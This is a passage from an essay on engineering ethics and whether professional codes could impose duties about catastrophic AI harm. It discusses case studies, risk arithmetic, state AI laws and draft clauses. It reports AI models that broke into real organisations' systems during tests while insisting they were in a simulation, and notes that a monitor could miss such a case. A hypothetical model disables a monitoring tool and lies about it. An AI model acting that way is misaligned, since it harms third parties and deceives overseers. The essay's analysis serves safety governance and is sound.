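The precautionary principle also suits governments better than individual engineers, because a government can make every developer in its territory wait, while an engineer can withhold only their own work. Support for the principle varies by region. Mitcham (2021) observes in *Engineering Existential Risks* that the European Commission adopted it, while corporations in the United States paid for public relations campaigns against it.

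Mitcham also discusses an argument by Davis that doesn't require estimating the probability of harm. Davis considered the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which had to work so far into the future that it seemed to engineers more like science fiction than engineering. He argued that engineers can plan only slightly beyond the time when they can expect suitable engineers to be around to manage the result, perhaps two or three generations. In his view, anyone planning further ahead is no longer doing so as an engineer, and he concluded that engineers should refuse projects like Yucca Mountain. Mitcham suggests that such a professional duty might restrain engineering that creates existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects).

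Davis's limit concerns planning for the distant future, but people start using an AI model within weeks. Applying the limit to AI would require arguing that engineers who cannot predict what a model will do are just as far outside their competence as engineers planning for the distant future. That is plausible for some models. But refusing the work can also have bad consequences. In the Yucca Mountain example, the waste exists whether or not anyone builds a repository for it. Likewise, if careful engineers refuse to work on frontier models, less careful ones may build them instead.

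### The Citicorp tower

Engineers usually discuss these questions through cases, and the best-known case about a calculated risk is the Citicorp tower in Manhattan. The 59-storey building stands on columns at the middle of its sides because a church occupied one corner of the site. In 1978, a year after the building was finished, an undergraduate, Diane Hartley, asked about winds striking the corners. New York's building code required the designers to consider only winds striking the flat sides. Her question led the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, to recheck the wind tunnel results.

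LeMessurier found that the weakest joint was on the thirtieth floor, and that if it failed the whole building would collapse. According to Joe Morgenstern's 1995 account in the New Yorker, excerpted on Longreads, a storm strong enough to break the joint had a one in sixteen chance of occurring in any year. A tuned mass damper, which steadied the building against the wind, reduced the chance to one in fifty-five, but it ran on electricity, which a major storm could cut off. By those figures, the chance of collapse over ten years was about 17% with the damper working and 48% without it.

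Engineers Ireland reports that a collapse could have put up to 200,000 people at risk. LeMessurier told Citicorp on 2 August, and crews began reinforcing the tower's diagonal braces at night while tenants used the building by day. On 1 September, with the work unfinished, Hurricane Ella approached the city and then turned away. *Blown Away*, an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says the episode stayed secret until Morgenstern's story appeared.

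On his own figures, LeMessurier had a duty to act under every test. He could foresee the collapse because he had calculated its probability, his calculations were documented evidence, and reinforcing the braces would prevent the harm. Even if a collapse had killed only 2,000 people, a one-in-sixteen annual chance would mean 125 expected deaths a year, which easily justifies the repair. The secrecy is harder to defend, because the tenants and neighbours could not protect themselves from a danger they did not know about, and so were "the public" in Luegenbiehl and Davis's sense.

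However, the calculation may have been wrong. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) modelled a similar tower using modern wind tunnel data. They found that the loads on the diagonal braces, relative to their strength, were about a quarter lower in corner winds than in winds against the flat sides. Duthinh concludes in the NIST article that if the tower was safe in face-on winds, it was also safe in corner winds, and the reinforcement was unnecessary.

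This does not settle the matter, because the tower's original wind tunnel tests are still confidential. Park and colleagues instead used data from a model of an isolated building in open terrain, so they could not determine how Manhattan's neighbouring buildings would have changed the result. In any case, LeMessurier's duty depended on what he had good reason to believe in 1978, which was that the tower was dangerous.

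The dispute also shows what engineers mean by a calculable risk. Four decades later, other engineers could analyze the same question with a better method and identify what they thought was the mistake. People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe have no agreed calculation to repeat.

### The flooding opinions

NSPE's Board has come closer to stating a threshold in its opinions on climate change. In case 21-2, *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare–Climate Change Induced Conditions*, a developer plans a health care facility whose access road crosses a tidal saltmarsh. Engineer A is to replace a small culvert under the road with a small bridge that lets more water through. The local rules require the crossing to be designed for a 25-year storm and assume that future weather will resemble past weather.

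Engineer A suspects that, as seas rise, the new crossing may make some upstream homes uninhabitable a decade or more earlier than they would be without it. He proposes a complex and expensive study of the twenty homes at risk. The developer tells him to proceed without the study unless the regulators ask for it.

The Board decided that Engineer A had to consider future climate effects where they were "reasonably likely and significant", even if the law did not require it. He needed to understand the subject well enough to judge that the potential for flooding justified a detailed study, but he did not have to be an expert modeller. If the developer still refused to pay for the study, Engineer A should propose describing the concern in an engineering report for regulators and the public, and if the developer refused that too, he should withdraw. If he had thought serious harm unlikely, he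 might have been able to continue, provided he stated publicly and in writing that confirming this would take more analysis.

The opinion is useful because the duty to investigate begins before anyone knows how likely the harm is. But the Board was inconsistent about when the engineer should then report the concern. It formally concluded that Engineer A should do so if he is "reasonably certain" of harm, which is a much stricter standard than "reasonably likely". An engineer who wanted the study because he was unsure would be unlikely to meet it.

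Neither phrase necessarily excludes a 1% chance of catastrophe. Engineers routinely design for events with a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and in case 18-9, NSPE's *Public Health and Safety–Building Codes to Address Environmental Risk*, the Board supported an engineer who insisted on doing so. He wanted a coastal housing development to withstand a 100-year storm surge, in an area with no building code, but the developer refused because of the cost. The Board presumed that the engineer's judgment was reasonable and in good faith, described the risk to life and property as "substantial", and told him to withdraw if he could not persuade the developer.

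A storm with a 1% annual chance has about a 26% chance of occurring within thirty years, so the Board's view makes sense for houses. By analogy, an AI system with a 1% annual chance of killing millions of people would qualify as a substantial risk. The Board trusted the engineer's judgment on storm surges partly because that judgment rested on weather data and a recently developed algorithm. An engineer with only a strong intuition about AI would deserve less trust.

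A later Board opinion weakens the analogy. In the flood wall case, the Board told Engineer K to continue with a design that could send water into a poor neighbourhood in an unlikely, very large flood. The client there was an elected council, and the flood might have been much rarer than a 100-year storm. Still, an engineer who read all these opinions would learn that improbable floods sometimes justify withdrawal, but not how probable a flood must be.

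### The driverless car and the missing test

In NSPE's case 16-5, *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare–Driverless/Autonomous Vehicle*, the Board considered an engineer advising a car manufacturer on the risks of a driverless system. The team had to decide whether, in an unavoidable crash, the car should protect its passengers or hit something like a telephone pole, injuring them to avoid possibly killing a pedestrian or cyclist.

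The Board answered that the car should harm as few people as possible. On the wider uncertainty, it told the engineer to express any safety concerns clearly, explore technical ways to reduce the risks and, "if necessary", propose further study before anyone used the system. It did not explain when further study becomes necessary, what result would be good enough, or what the engineer should do if the company declined.

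This is tolerable for cars. A faulty driverless system may kill people, but the crashes happen one at a time, and engineers can investigate each one and change the software. Developers might not get the chance to learn from an AI catastrophe, so if a study had no agreed end point, they would have to either wait indefinitely or release the system when they lost patience.

Case 96-4, an older software case that the Board discussed in the same opinion, is a better model for AI. An engineer had tested software for facilities such as nuclear and water plants, and the software was safe under existing standards. He knew that a standards body was about to release draft standards that the software might not meet. More tests would delay the software by at least six months, put the client at a competitive disadvantage and contribute to higher utility rates.

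The Board decided that he had to recommend the tests and explain why. He was to base the recommendation only on technical findings and leave the company to weigh the costs separately. His duty began when he learned of a better test, and he did not have to show that the software was probably dangerous. Similarly, if researchers published a better way to find out whether models deceive their testers, an engineer could have a duty to recommend it without first settling how likely a catastrophe was.

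### What happens if engineers use the disputed number

The expected number of deaths from a harm depends heavily on its probability. If a new AI model might kill ten million people, the expected deaths are ten million multiplied by the probability, which is 100,000 at 1%, 1,000 at 0.01%, and 10 at 0.0001%.

Now suppose that three more months of safety work would halve the risk, but 500 people would die because hospitals would get the model later. All these numbers are invented.

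| Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths if released now | Expected deaths the delay prevents | Lives the delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 5 | 500 |

The delay saves lives on balance if *p* × 0.5 × 10,000,000 is greater than 500, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, so the break-even point is 0.01%. An engineer who believes the 1% estimate should refuse to support an immediate release, while a colleague who believes the 0.0001% estimate should support it, because on that estimate the delay would kill a hundred times as many people as it saved. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, so a disciplinary panel could not say which of them had acted wrongly without deciding whose estimate was right.

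Some people think that ten million deaths at once are worse than ten million separate deaths, because a society might never recover. Counting simultaneous deaths ten times as heavily would lower the break-even point to 0.001%. But the engineers would still disagree, because their estimates fall on both sides of that figure too.

### Why "paramount" does not settle it

An engineer might try to avoid weighing the probability of harm against the benefits by appealing to the paramountcy clause. If "paramount" meant absolute priority, any chance of killing members of the public would outweigh any benefit to a client.

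Absolute priority would make engineering impossible. Suppose somebody claims that an update to a spreadsheet program has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is only 0.008, but the engineers would have to cancel the update. They could never refute the claim, because nobody can prove that the chance is exactly zero.

Giving the public absolute priority would not resolve the example of the delayed model either. The hospital patients are also members of the public, and an engineer cannot choose between two groups of the public by ranking the public above the client.

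Expected deaths are a better guide than absolute priority, but people can abuse the calculation in a similar way. If the person objecting to the spreadsheet added that extinction would also prevent a thousand trillion future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance would amount to 1,000 expected lives lost, and anyone could win any argument by imagining a big enough disaster. Engineers therefore need some minimum evidence before they count a claimed probability. The Board applied such a minimum when it called an untested suspicion about a bridge wall "surmise and speculation".

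Luegenbiehl and Davis read "paramount" as ranking public safety above the client's interests, which avoids the problem. The ranking applies once there is a danger worth worrying about, but it doesn't settle how much danger that takes.

### Why assessment and disclosure fare better

Duties to assess and disclose a danger depend much less on the disputed probability. Suppose a company could spend two weeks investigating why its model tried to copy itself, while other work on the release continued. An engineer who believes the 1% estimate will consider the investigation essential. The colleague who believes the 0.0001% estimate will expect it to find nothing, but has little reason to object.

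The same goes for disclosure. Both engineers could sign a report stating that the model tried to copy itself in three tests out of 4,000 and that the company's specialists disagree about the cause. A panel could later compare the report with the test logs. If an engineer had left out the three tests, the panel could find a breach without deciding whether the model would have caused a catastrophe.

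The duties to assess and disclose have limits. An investigation that delayed the release would have drawbacks, as the engineer in the 1996 software case knew. Publishing everything about a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals, so some disclosures should go only to a regulator or another qualified reviewer. Assessment and disclosure make a danger harder to ignore, but someone still has to decide what to do about it, and a company can read an honest report and release the model the next day.

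### What AI systems did in 2026

The range of estimates would matter less if AI catastrophe were becoming less speculative. There is now much better evidence about how advanced models fail. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

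Anthropic found two recurring problems. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to cause harm to finish their task. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic replayed parts of this incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

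Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it revised that view and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. Its testing before release had not revealed misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend) of this severity. One type of monitor would also have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to treat the situation as having no real stakes.

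Some findings were reassuring. The models did not try to hide their actions, coordinate with other copies, or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. One stopped without being told to when it identified its target as real, though in most reruns it carried on. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. In a simulation of the worst incident, two newer models behaved harmfully roughly 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

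None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe. The 30% and 80% come from a situation that Anthropic designed to provoke the behaviour. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack anyone, so dividing the four incidents by that total would be meaningless.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

The kind of AI catastrophe people fear most would happen only if future models kept such faults or developed worse ones, at least one of those models could do enormous damage, the safeguards failed, and people couldn't stop the damage in time. The break-ins are evidence about faults and safeguards, but they provide much less evidence about whether damage could reach that scale or whether people could stop it.

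Disagreements about each step compound. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would put the chance of catastrophe at about 6%. Someone who gives each a 10% chance would put it at 0.01%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how two sensible people can look at the same incidents and reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than 600.

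Developers mostly describe the danger in words rather than numbers. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice as "very unlikely". It also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that models' abilities might change suddenly as they grow. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". These ratings are little help to an engineer trying to apply a threshold, since "low" could describe any of the three probabilities in the table.

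METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

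Engineers would be uncomfortable relying on this kind of safety. A weak bridge is safe while only bicycles cross it, but an engineer wouldn't approve it on that basis if heavier traffic were expected next year.

METR's later work on a related danger shows how hard De George's evidence condition would be to meet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers AI systems that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An impartial observer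 outside the company therefore cannot see most of the best evidence, and the people who have seen it are unsure what much of it means.

### How far apart the experts are

Some researchers think the danger is large. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, has long warned of a substantial risk that AI systems will take control from people. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported a similar warning in September, after a colleague of the researcher resigned over such concerns.

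It is hard to know how much weight to give these warnings. Mitcham cites the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette's argument that technical experts tend to underestimate the risks of their own technologies, which would make a warning from inside an AI developer more worrying. But people who believe AI will be extraordinarily powerful are probably more likely to work on it, so the views of people at these companies may not be typical.

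Sceptics differ in what they doubt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society more than the pace of progress in AI's capabilities will. They also want a wide range of defences, with more emphasis on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety concerns are a major reason organisations take decades to adopt new AI methods in important work. Their example was a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

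Slow adoption is a good reason not to assume that a powerful model will immediately run hospitals or power stations. But it doesn't protect an organisation from a model that enters its systems without permission, though resilience might. The break-ins happened before anyone outside had chosen to adopt the models for anything.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, tracing current debates about AI to 1990s science fiction in which machines suddenly become superintelligent and either eliminate humanity or serve it. They call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the discussion. They may be right about the idea's origin, but a fear that starts in fiction can still turn out to be justified. The incidents that Anthropic investigated have to be judged on their own evidence.

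AI catastrophe therefore remains speculative, but the risk of an AI model attacking a real organisation during a badly isolated test no longer is. An engineer who now runs such a test without checking whether the model can reach the internet could not plausibly call a resulting break-in unforeseeable.

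## Could a clause on catastrophic AI harm be written?

A professional body could write such a clause by taking the definition from existing law and the structure from the architects' code of ethics. Most of the objections that held up ASCE's environmental canon for twenty years have workable answers. But better drafting can't resolve one objection, which is that people who build advanced models disagree about whether refusing to work on them makes anyone safer.

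### Borrowing a definition

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) applies to frontier developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model, or use of it, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

In the incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law excludes risks from information that the public could already find elsewhere in much the same form.

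The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same definition. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has adopted a nearly identical definition in a law that takes effect the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

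Legislators changed the threshold during drafting. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, while a later Assembly analysis gives more than 50. New York's original State Senate text set it at 100 or more. No engineer could derive either figure from a theory of AI, but a threshold can still be useful without such a derivation, as a speed limit is to drivers.

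### What the numbers settle

A disciplinary panel could apply the threshold without debating the meaning of "catastrophe". If faulty driverless cars killed 200 people in 200 separate crashes, no single crash would reach the threshold, and only engineers' ordinary duties to the public would apply. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property would count even if nobody was hurt, but a fall in a company's share price would not, because the New York law excludes lost equity value.

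Fifty is also a fairly low threshold. The Quebec Bridge collapse, which killed 75 people, exceeded it. A low threshold could make a clause easier to adopt, because an engineer who finds talk of human extinction absurd can still accept a duty concerning a chemical attack that injures 60 people.

But the threshold does not settle how likely the event must be. That depends on the words "foreseeable and material", and the laws put no figure on them. A 10% chance of 60 deaths means 6 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths means 10. If a panel took "material" to mean a chance of at least 1%, it would count the first risk and ignore the second, even though the second has more expected deaths.

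Earlier language in New York's RAISE Act would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Gluck (2026) in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Few speculative harms could have met that test. Dropping it made the law broader but removed one of the few indications of how probable a harm must be.

A code should therefore borrow only part of SB 53's definition. It could define "catastrophic harm" as an event of the size and kind described there, without the words "foreseeable and material". Each clause could then state what evidence triggers the duty. A reasonable trigger would be "credible evidence", meaning a test result, an incident or a written technical assessment that a competent person could examine. An unsupported claim that a spreadsheet update might kill everyone would not qualify, but logs of a model disabling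 its monitor would, however likely or unlikely people think a catastrophe is.

### Keeping ideals apart from rules

The drafter also has to decide which duties a panel should enforce. The American Institute of Architects' *2026 Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2026) has three tiers. Its canons are broad principles, its ethical standards are goals members should aspire to, and its rules of conduct are mandatory. Only a breach of the rules can lead to discipline, which ranges from a confidential admonition to loss of membership.

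The code's treatment of the environment shows why this is useful. Under one standard, architects should set ambitious goals with clients for cutting greenhouse gas emissions on every project. An architect who settles for a modest goal has fallen short of an ideal but faces no penalty. A separate rule requires architects to make reasonable efforts to inform clients of environmental impacts that they reasonably believe may occur. The word "may" extends the rule to uncertain harm, and a panel can check compliance by reading the correspondence. ASCE and NSPE tried to fit the ideal and the duty into one sentence, which is partly why they had so much trouble with the verb.

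A mandatory rule can still require very little. Under another of the architects' rules, members "shall consider with their clients" the environmental effects of project decisions, which one short conversation would probably satisfy. Tiers also make it easy for a society to classify every controversial duty as an ideal and claim to have dealt with the subject. But a duty can start as an ideal and become a rule once the profession knows how to carry it out. The architects' board can make such a change by a two-thirds vote.

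### Four draft clauses

The four clauses below are the author's own illustrations and do not come from any existing code. They run from weakest to strongest.

1. Engineers should consider whether an AI system that they help to build, release or use could cause catastrophic harm.
2. An engineer who has credible evidence that an AI system could cause catastrophic harm shall take reasonable steps to have a competent person assess it. The engineer shall give those who decide on the system's release or internal use a written account of the evidence, the assessment and what remains unknown.
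3. If those people overrule the engineer's written objection while the evidence remains unresolved, the engineer shall promptly notify the public authority responsible for AI safety, disclosing only the confidential information that it needs.
4. An engineer shall not take part in training, releasing or using an AI system that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

Clause 1 would be the easiest to adopt because it requires no forecast and is unlikely to lead to lawsuits. It is also nearly impossible to break, since an engineer can comply by thinking about the question for ten minutes. It would belong among the ideals, where it could at least give a junior engineer a professional reason to raise the subject in a meeting.

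Clause 2 has a firm verb and a duty that members can perform. An engineer who doesn't understand the evidence can hand it to somebody who does, which answers most of the objection about competence. "Reasonable steps" is somewhat vague. A junior tester might only need to send an email, while a head of safety who could order a study would have to order one. Guidance with two or three examples would clarify the phrase better than a longer clause.

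Liability is the main difficulty with clause 2. A plaintiff's lawyer would look for a written account of the danger after a disaster, so a cautious company may prefer its engineers to report dangers by phone. The American Institute of Architects tries to limit this problem by stating that its code does not define the standard of care and should not be used as evidence in a civil action against an architect. That is more direct than ASCE's footnote, although a private society can't decide what evidence a court admits. A written account would, however, protect an engineer whose managers later claimed that nobody had warned them.

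The drafter could avoid words such as "extinction", "pause" and "superintelligence", which some members would associate with one side of the political debate. The borrowed definition has political associations too, because the New York law is, according to Wiley's alert, in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state laws with federal legislation. But support for disclosure is broader than support for stricter regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulation should begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Clause 2 should be fairly safe from the kind of objection that one ASCE district raised about sustainable development.

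### Why notifying and refusing are harder to draft

Clause 3 resembles an existing rule for architects. If an employer or client makes a decision that breaks a law or regulation and, in the architect's judgment, will materially harm public safety, the architect must advise against it, refuse to consent to it, and report it to the building inspector or a similar official. The architect doesn't have to report it if the matter can be resolved satisfactorily another way.

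That rule is easier to follow because it depends on a breach of the law, and because building inspectors exist. A company can release a dangerous AI model without breaking any law, so clause 3 would have to cover lawful decisions as well. Finding the right authority is also harder. California requires its Office of Emergency Services to give developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review reports from the public, so an engineer who used this channel might never get an answer.

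Another defect of Clause 3 is that an engineer who expected trouble could avoid the duty by never objecting, and so never being overruled. The drafter could fix this by also requiring notification if the company goes ahead before a competent person has assessed the evidence. A panel could check the order of events from the dates on the documents.

Clause 3 would give members a different reason to worry about liability. The architects' confidentiality rule allows disclosures that their code requires, but a code cannot release an employee from a contract. Engineers who followed clause 3 would therefore face a real risk of liability unless the law protected them, as SB 53 does for some employees.

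Clause 4 has the strongest verb, but it may be the least useful of the four. To apply the word "unreasonable", members would have to estimate a probability that experts can't agree on. An engineer who stayed on a project might face an accusation years later, once the outcome was known. The clause also comes closest to taking a side on whether companies should be building these systems at all.

However, codes can prohibit some work outright. Architects may not knowingly design spaces intended for execution, even where execution is legal. They also may not design spaces for torture, including prolonged solitary confinement. The commentary defines solitary confinement as at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact, and prolonged as more than 15 consecutive days. These figures come from a United Nations resolution. An engineering society could similarly take the figure of 50 people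 from SB 53.

However, the prison figures describe a planned use of a room, which an architect can find out from the client, while the figure of 50 people describes an outcome that nobody at the company wants and that may never happen. A ban based on intent would work for AI in some cases. For example, engineers could promise not to help build a system intended to design biological weapons, and few would object. But the promise would not cover a model that escaped control by accident.

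### One release, four answers

Suppose that Rivera, an engineer at a frontier developer, has to approve a new model's release. In 2,000 tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, the model switched off a monitoring tool four times and then gave a false account of what it had done. The evaluators cannot rule out worse behaviour after release, partly because the model may recognise when it is being tested. Three more weeks of work might explain the four cases, but the managers want Rivera's approval by Friday.

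The details are invented, but the uncertainty is realistic. In its August risk report, Anthropic rated undetected severe misalignment "very unlikely", but based this on several weaker judgments, including that its experience with earlier models made such misalignment "unlikely". It thought safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment existed. It also listed as a limitation that models might recognise evaluations more often than it believed. Rivera could likewise think the release will probably be fine but be unable to rule out a disaster.

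Under clause 1, Rivera has to think about the four cases and can then sign.

Under clause 2, Rivera has to ask for a competent investigation and record in a memo what happened, what the evaluators concluded and what they could not test. If the managers refuse to wait, Rivera has still complied. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if the company later announced that testing had raised no concerns, the memo would be strong evidence against the company.

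If Rivera objects in writing and the managers go ahead, clause 3 would require Rivera to notify an authority. However, the four cases might not qualify as a critical safety incident under California law. The law covers deception that a model uses to subvert its developer's controls, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, as these tests were. Rivera's report would be stronger if the company's published safety framework had promised to explain such results before any release. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and Gluck gives the maximum penalty in California as $1 million per violation.

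Under clause 4, Rivera has to decide whether the risk is unreasonable. Four cases in 2,000 is a misbehaviour rate of 0.2% in tests meant to provoke it, which doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. A conscientious engineer might approve the release or refuse to sign, and a panel would have no good basis for disciplining the engineer in either case.

### When engineers agree on the danger but not on the remedy

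A better estimate of the risk would not remove the difficulty with clause 4. Even if Rivera and a colleague agreed on the exact chance of a catastrophe, they could still disagree about whether refusing would reduce it.

Engineers mostly know which choice is cautious when they deal with an ordinary structure. If a bridge may collapse, closing it protects the people who would have crossed it, even if they have to take a detour. But even people who are frightened of advanced AI disagree about which choices are cautious.

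Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

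The article's sources were anonymous, and counting them cannot show how many employees hold each view. Worried employees probably have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the article is good evidence that people who know the models unusually well disagree about what to do with them.

There is a plausible case for each course. Stopping ends an engineer's contribution to the danger, though a rival may carry on. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. Staying at a company makes sense for an engineer who thinks the problem is fixable and can influence the work. It makes less sense if executives will choose profits over safety, as some employees told Axios they feared. Other engineers might do more good by leaving to strengthen hospitals, power grids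 and software against attack, which is closer to the resilience that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend.

Even withholding a model from the public may not be the cautious choice. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the Anthropic spokesperson said. In its risk report, Anthropic judged that several kinds of misalignment were less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through the company's own use. If that is right, most of that danger could remain even if Rivera blocked the release.

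Whether an engineer's refusal reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on whether enough colleagues also refuse. Suppose the risk is 1% if a careful engineer stays and 1.2% if that engineer refuses and someone less careful takes over. If enough colleagues also refuse, the company delays the model and the risk falls to 0.5%. Let *q* be the chance that enough of them do. Refusing reduces the risk only if 0.5*q* + 1.2(1 − *q*) is less than 1, which means that *q* must be above about 29%.

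On these invented numbers, an engineer who expects to act alone should stay, but should refuse if a shared rule makes it likely enough that others will too. This is a numerical version of Luegenbiehl and Davis's case for a professional convention. It is the best argument for clause 4, because a code might make refusal worthwhile for engineers who would otherwise be acting alone.

But an engineer could reject the numbers. Someone who thinks a delay would help a more reckless rival might put the risk after a delay at 1.5%. On that estimate, refusing would increase the risk no matter how many colleagues joined in. Clause 4 would require such engineers to do something they believed, with some reason, made the public less safe.

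### Requiring a procedure instead of an answer

One reply is that a code can require engineers to follow a procedure without telling them what to conclude. State law already works largely this way. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the decision is left to the developer. Gluck points out that neither the California law nor the New York law explicitly requires any particular test.

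The reply works well for clause 2. Engineers who want to stop and engineers who stay to argue for better safeguards both need a record of the evidence. An optimist should be willing to sign an accurate account of four unexplained test results. Engineers who want to strengthen society's defences gain less, because hospitals get no warning from a memo that stays inside the company. These engineers would need clause 3 or some form of publication.

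A procedure is not perfectly neutral. A three-week investigation causes a three-week delay, which matters to someone who thinks speed saves lives. A company can also follow a procedure badly by choosing an easy test or a friendly assessor. Written thresholds still require judgment, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold show.

The procedure should probably include a narrow duty to refuse. Clause 4 could become: "An engineer shall not approve the release or internal use of an AI system if there is credible evidence that it could cause catastrophic harm and no competent person has assessed that evidence." This wouldn't require anyone to estimate the chance of disaster or to leave the company. A panel would only have to determine whether a competent person had assessed the evidence before the engineer signed.

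Robert Lund's decision about Challenger shows why the narrow duty might be worth having. The engineers' warning reached the Space Center but did not stop the launch. A comparable rule for rockets would have barred Lund from approving the launch until someone had properly tested the O-rings in the cold, even if he could not prove that they would fail.

In Rivera's case, the narrow duty would justify withholding approval on Friday, but it might not help three weeks later. If the investigation is competent and the evaluators still disagree, Rivera has met every procedural requirement and may sign or refuse. Someone then has to decide how much unexplained misbehaviour is too much. A public regulator may be better suited to that decision than a professional code. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would require approval before an advanced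 model's release.

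## Whom could such a duty bind, and who would enforce it?

The draft clauses would bind Rivera, the engineer asked to approve a release by Friday, only if Rivera belonged to a society that had adopted them or held a licence that required them. Most people who build AI models probably have no such membership or licence. ACM, whose code covers machine learning most fully, investigates only a few complaints a year under it. Some writers therefore want to require AI developers to hold a licence, and others want to put the duty on the companies that employ them.

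### Why most American engineers need no licence

Wyoming passed the first American licensing law for engineers in 1907, because people with no training were drawing inaccurate maps for irrigation permits. Swenty and Swenty (2023), in *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions*, recount that ASCE opposed licensing at first. It thought civil engineers should regulate themselves and helped defeat licensing bills in four states between 1909 and 1911. By 1950 every state had a licensing law.

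From about 1940, industrial companies asked legislatures to exempt their employees from these laws rather than repeal them. According to the engineer William Bracken, they argued that the public did not also need licensing if a firm took responsibility for its engineers' work and was liable for their negligence.

The companies largely got their way. Swenty and Swenty checked the licensing laws of all fifty states, the District of Columbia and four territories as of January 2023, and found exemptions in every one. Thirty-eight states exempted engineers in manufacturing, and 38 exempted people in defence, space or aerospace. Fifteen exempted people in research and development, which probably best describes a frontier developer's technical staff. In 1978, the most recent year for which they give a figure, only about 30% of the country's roughly one million practising engineers had a licence.

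Engineering societies disagree about whether this is a problem. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls for an end to the exemptions, on the grounds that exempt engineers escape the enforceable duties that licensed ones have. *Industrial Exemption* (2014), from the mechanical engineers' society ASME, supports the exemption for companies that are properly insured and have adequate safeguards. ASME's position is reasonable for a company that makes pumps, but much less so for catastrophic harm, because insurance that covers a burst boiler will not cover an attack that kills a million people, and the company might not survive long enough to be sued.

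Swenty and Swenty count the exemptions as a significant factor in several disasters, including Challenger. That is hard to establish, since the engineers at Thiokol opposed the launch without needing a licence to oblige them. Having a licence to lose, as well as a job, might have mattered more to Robert Lund when his boss asked him to think like a manager.

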